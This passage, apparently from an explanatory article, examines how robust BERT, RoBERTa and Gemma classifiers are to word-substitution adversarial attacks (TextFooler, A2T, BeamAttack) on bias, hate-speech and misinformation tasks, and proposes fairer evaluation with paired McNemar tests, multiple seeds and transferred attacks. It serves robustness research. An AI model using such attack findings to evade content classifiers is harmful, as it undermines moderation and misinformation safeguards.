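|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender bias | 43.6 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| BERT, political bias | 47.0 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| BERT, hate speech | 49.0 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, gender bias | 46.5 | 50.3 | 55.7 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa, political bias | 34.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 43.1 | 36.0 | 46.9 | 40.3 |

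In the paper's results, the success rate before the extra round rose with model size in five of the six cases, although according to the paper's text it decreased for both BERT and RoBERTa. BERT's average rose from 46.5% to 49.2%. RoBERTa's fell slightly, from 41.5% to 40.6%, entirely because of the hate speech result.

After the extra round, the large model did better in four of the six cases. Large encoders may need more labelled text before their size helps. When trained on 600 texts, the large BERT also had lower clean accuracy than the base BERT on all three tasks, so it probably hadn't trained well. A developer with a small dataset in Ukrainian or Tibetan would face the same problem.

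These encoders may have been tested on sets of 600 texts rather than the 1,000 the paper describes, because every accuracy reported for them is a multiple of 1/600, apart from rounding. With 600 texts, most of the differences between base and large models under a single attack are within sampling error. Among the exceptions, A2T fooled the large BERT 8.2 points more often than the base one on gender bias, while TextFooler fooled the large RoBERTa 7.5 points less often than the base one on hate speech.

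### BERT against Gemma

Przybyła and colleagues compared a much wider range of sizes on English misinformation tasks. They fine-tuned BERT and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a generative model from Google. The table gives the BODEGA score of the strongest attack on each model, where a higher score means the model is more fragile. The targeted attacks use only non-credible texts.

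| Task | Targeted: BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Untargeted: BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact-checking | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable, and that smaller ones may suit tasks with an active adversary. They base this on the targeted attacks, where BERT was more robust than the larger Gemma on three of the four tasks. Under untargeted attacks, the larger Gemma was more robust on biased news and propaganda, BERT was more robust on fact-checking, and the two were almost equal on rumours.

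Some of the targeted differences are also small for the number of texts involved. The rumour test set has 415 threads, and about a third of the dataset is non-credible, so the 0.05 gap between BERT and the larger Gemma is probably based on fewer than 140 threads. The clearest result is for a much smaller network, with 1 million parameters and no pretraining, which had the highest score in every comparison, though its lead was small on some tasks.

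BERT and Gemma differ in more than size. Gemma reads text from left to right, learned from different data, and was fine-tuned with QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added parameters while the rest stay fixed at reduced precision. The paper lists BERT at 340 million parameters, but the version it names is the base model, which has 110 million. Comparing the two sizes of Gemma better isolates the effect of size. Under targeted attacks, the larger Gemma was more robust on biased news and propaganda but less robust on fact-checking and rumours.

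### The same texts, attack and budget

A fair comparison gives every model the same texts, the same source of candidates, and the same limits on queries and changed words. It also reports results at several limits. For English, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that successful attacks changing one to three words were more common against BERT than against RoBERTa, but those changing four or more were more common against RoBERTa. A study with a cap of three words could therefore rank the models differently from one with no cap.

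Translated texts can help with comparisons between languages, but the attack may still differ from one language to another. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small LLaMA model on XNLI, which contains the same sentences translated into several languages. The replacement words came from a different BERT in each language, so a larger drop in performance in one language could mean that the victim model was weaker there or that the BERT proposed worse words.

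To isolate the effect of multilingual pretraining, researchers would need two encoders with the same architecture, training recipe and amount of text in the target language, with only one of them also trained on other languages. None of the pairs in the first table meets this condition. Conneau and colleagues trained a series of models on 7 to 100 languages to study the "curse of multilinguality". Running adversarial attacks on a similar series would be a good start.

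### A paired test

When two models face the same texts, a paired test can detect smaller differences than the separate margins above. It uses only the texts on which the models disagree. Take the texts that both classify correctly before the attack, and let *b* be the number on which the attack fools only model G and *c* the number on which it fools only model H. If the models are equally robust, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

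z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

In an invented example, an attack fools model G on 250 of 500 texts and model H on 225 of them. The 5-point difference in success rate (50% versus 45%) is within the 6.2-point margin of error for separate samples, so it looks like chance. Comparing the two models' outcomes on each text can change that conclusion.

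| | Models often agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both fooled | 200 | 130 |
| Only G fooled | 50 | 120 |
| Only H fooled | 25 | 95 |
| Neither fooled | 225 | 155 |
| z | 2.89 | 1.70 |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000 in the left column and about 9 times in 100 in the right column. The success rates are the same in both, so a reader can't run the test unless the study publishes the result for each text.

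### Several fine-tuning runs, fresh and transferred attacks

A paired test compares two trained classifiers, not their underlying encoders, and results can differ between fine-tuning runs of the same encoder. Suppose the success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two encoders then has a margin of error of about 8 points with one run of each, or about 4 points with five runs of each. Ahmed and colleagues used a single seed for all their Bangla models and say their most important next step is to repeat the experiment with more seeds.

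The study should also use both fresh and transferred attacks. A fresh attack searches for new replacements against each model, so it shows what a determined attacker could do. But it produces different altered texts for each model, and people may find more of one model's texts acceptable than the other's. A transferred attack tests every model on the same altered texts, which people need to check only once.

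Transferred attacks bias a comparison of G with H if the texts were written to fool G, because G is then certain to do badly on them. The texts should come from attacks on a third model that isn't closely related to either, and preferably from several such models. Transferred attacks are also weaker than attacks run directly on the model being tested. In the Hinglish study by Mamta and colleagues, most of BERT's gain from extra training on Hinglish disappeared when the attack searched for new adversarial texts.
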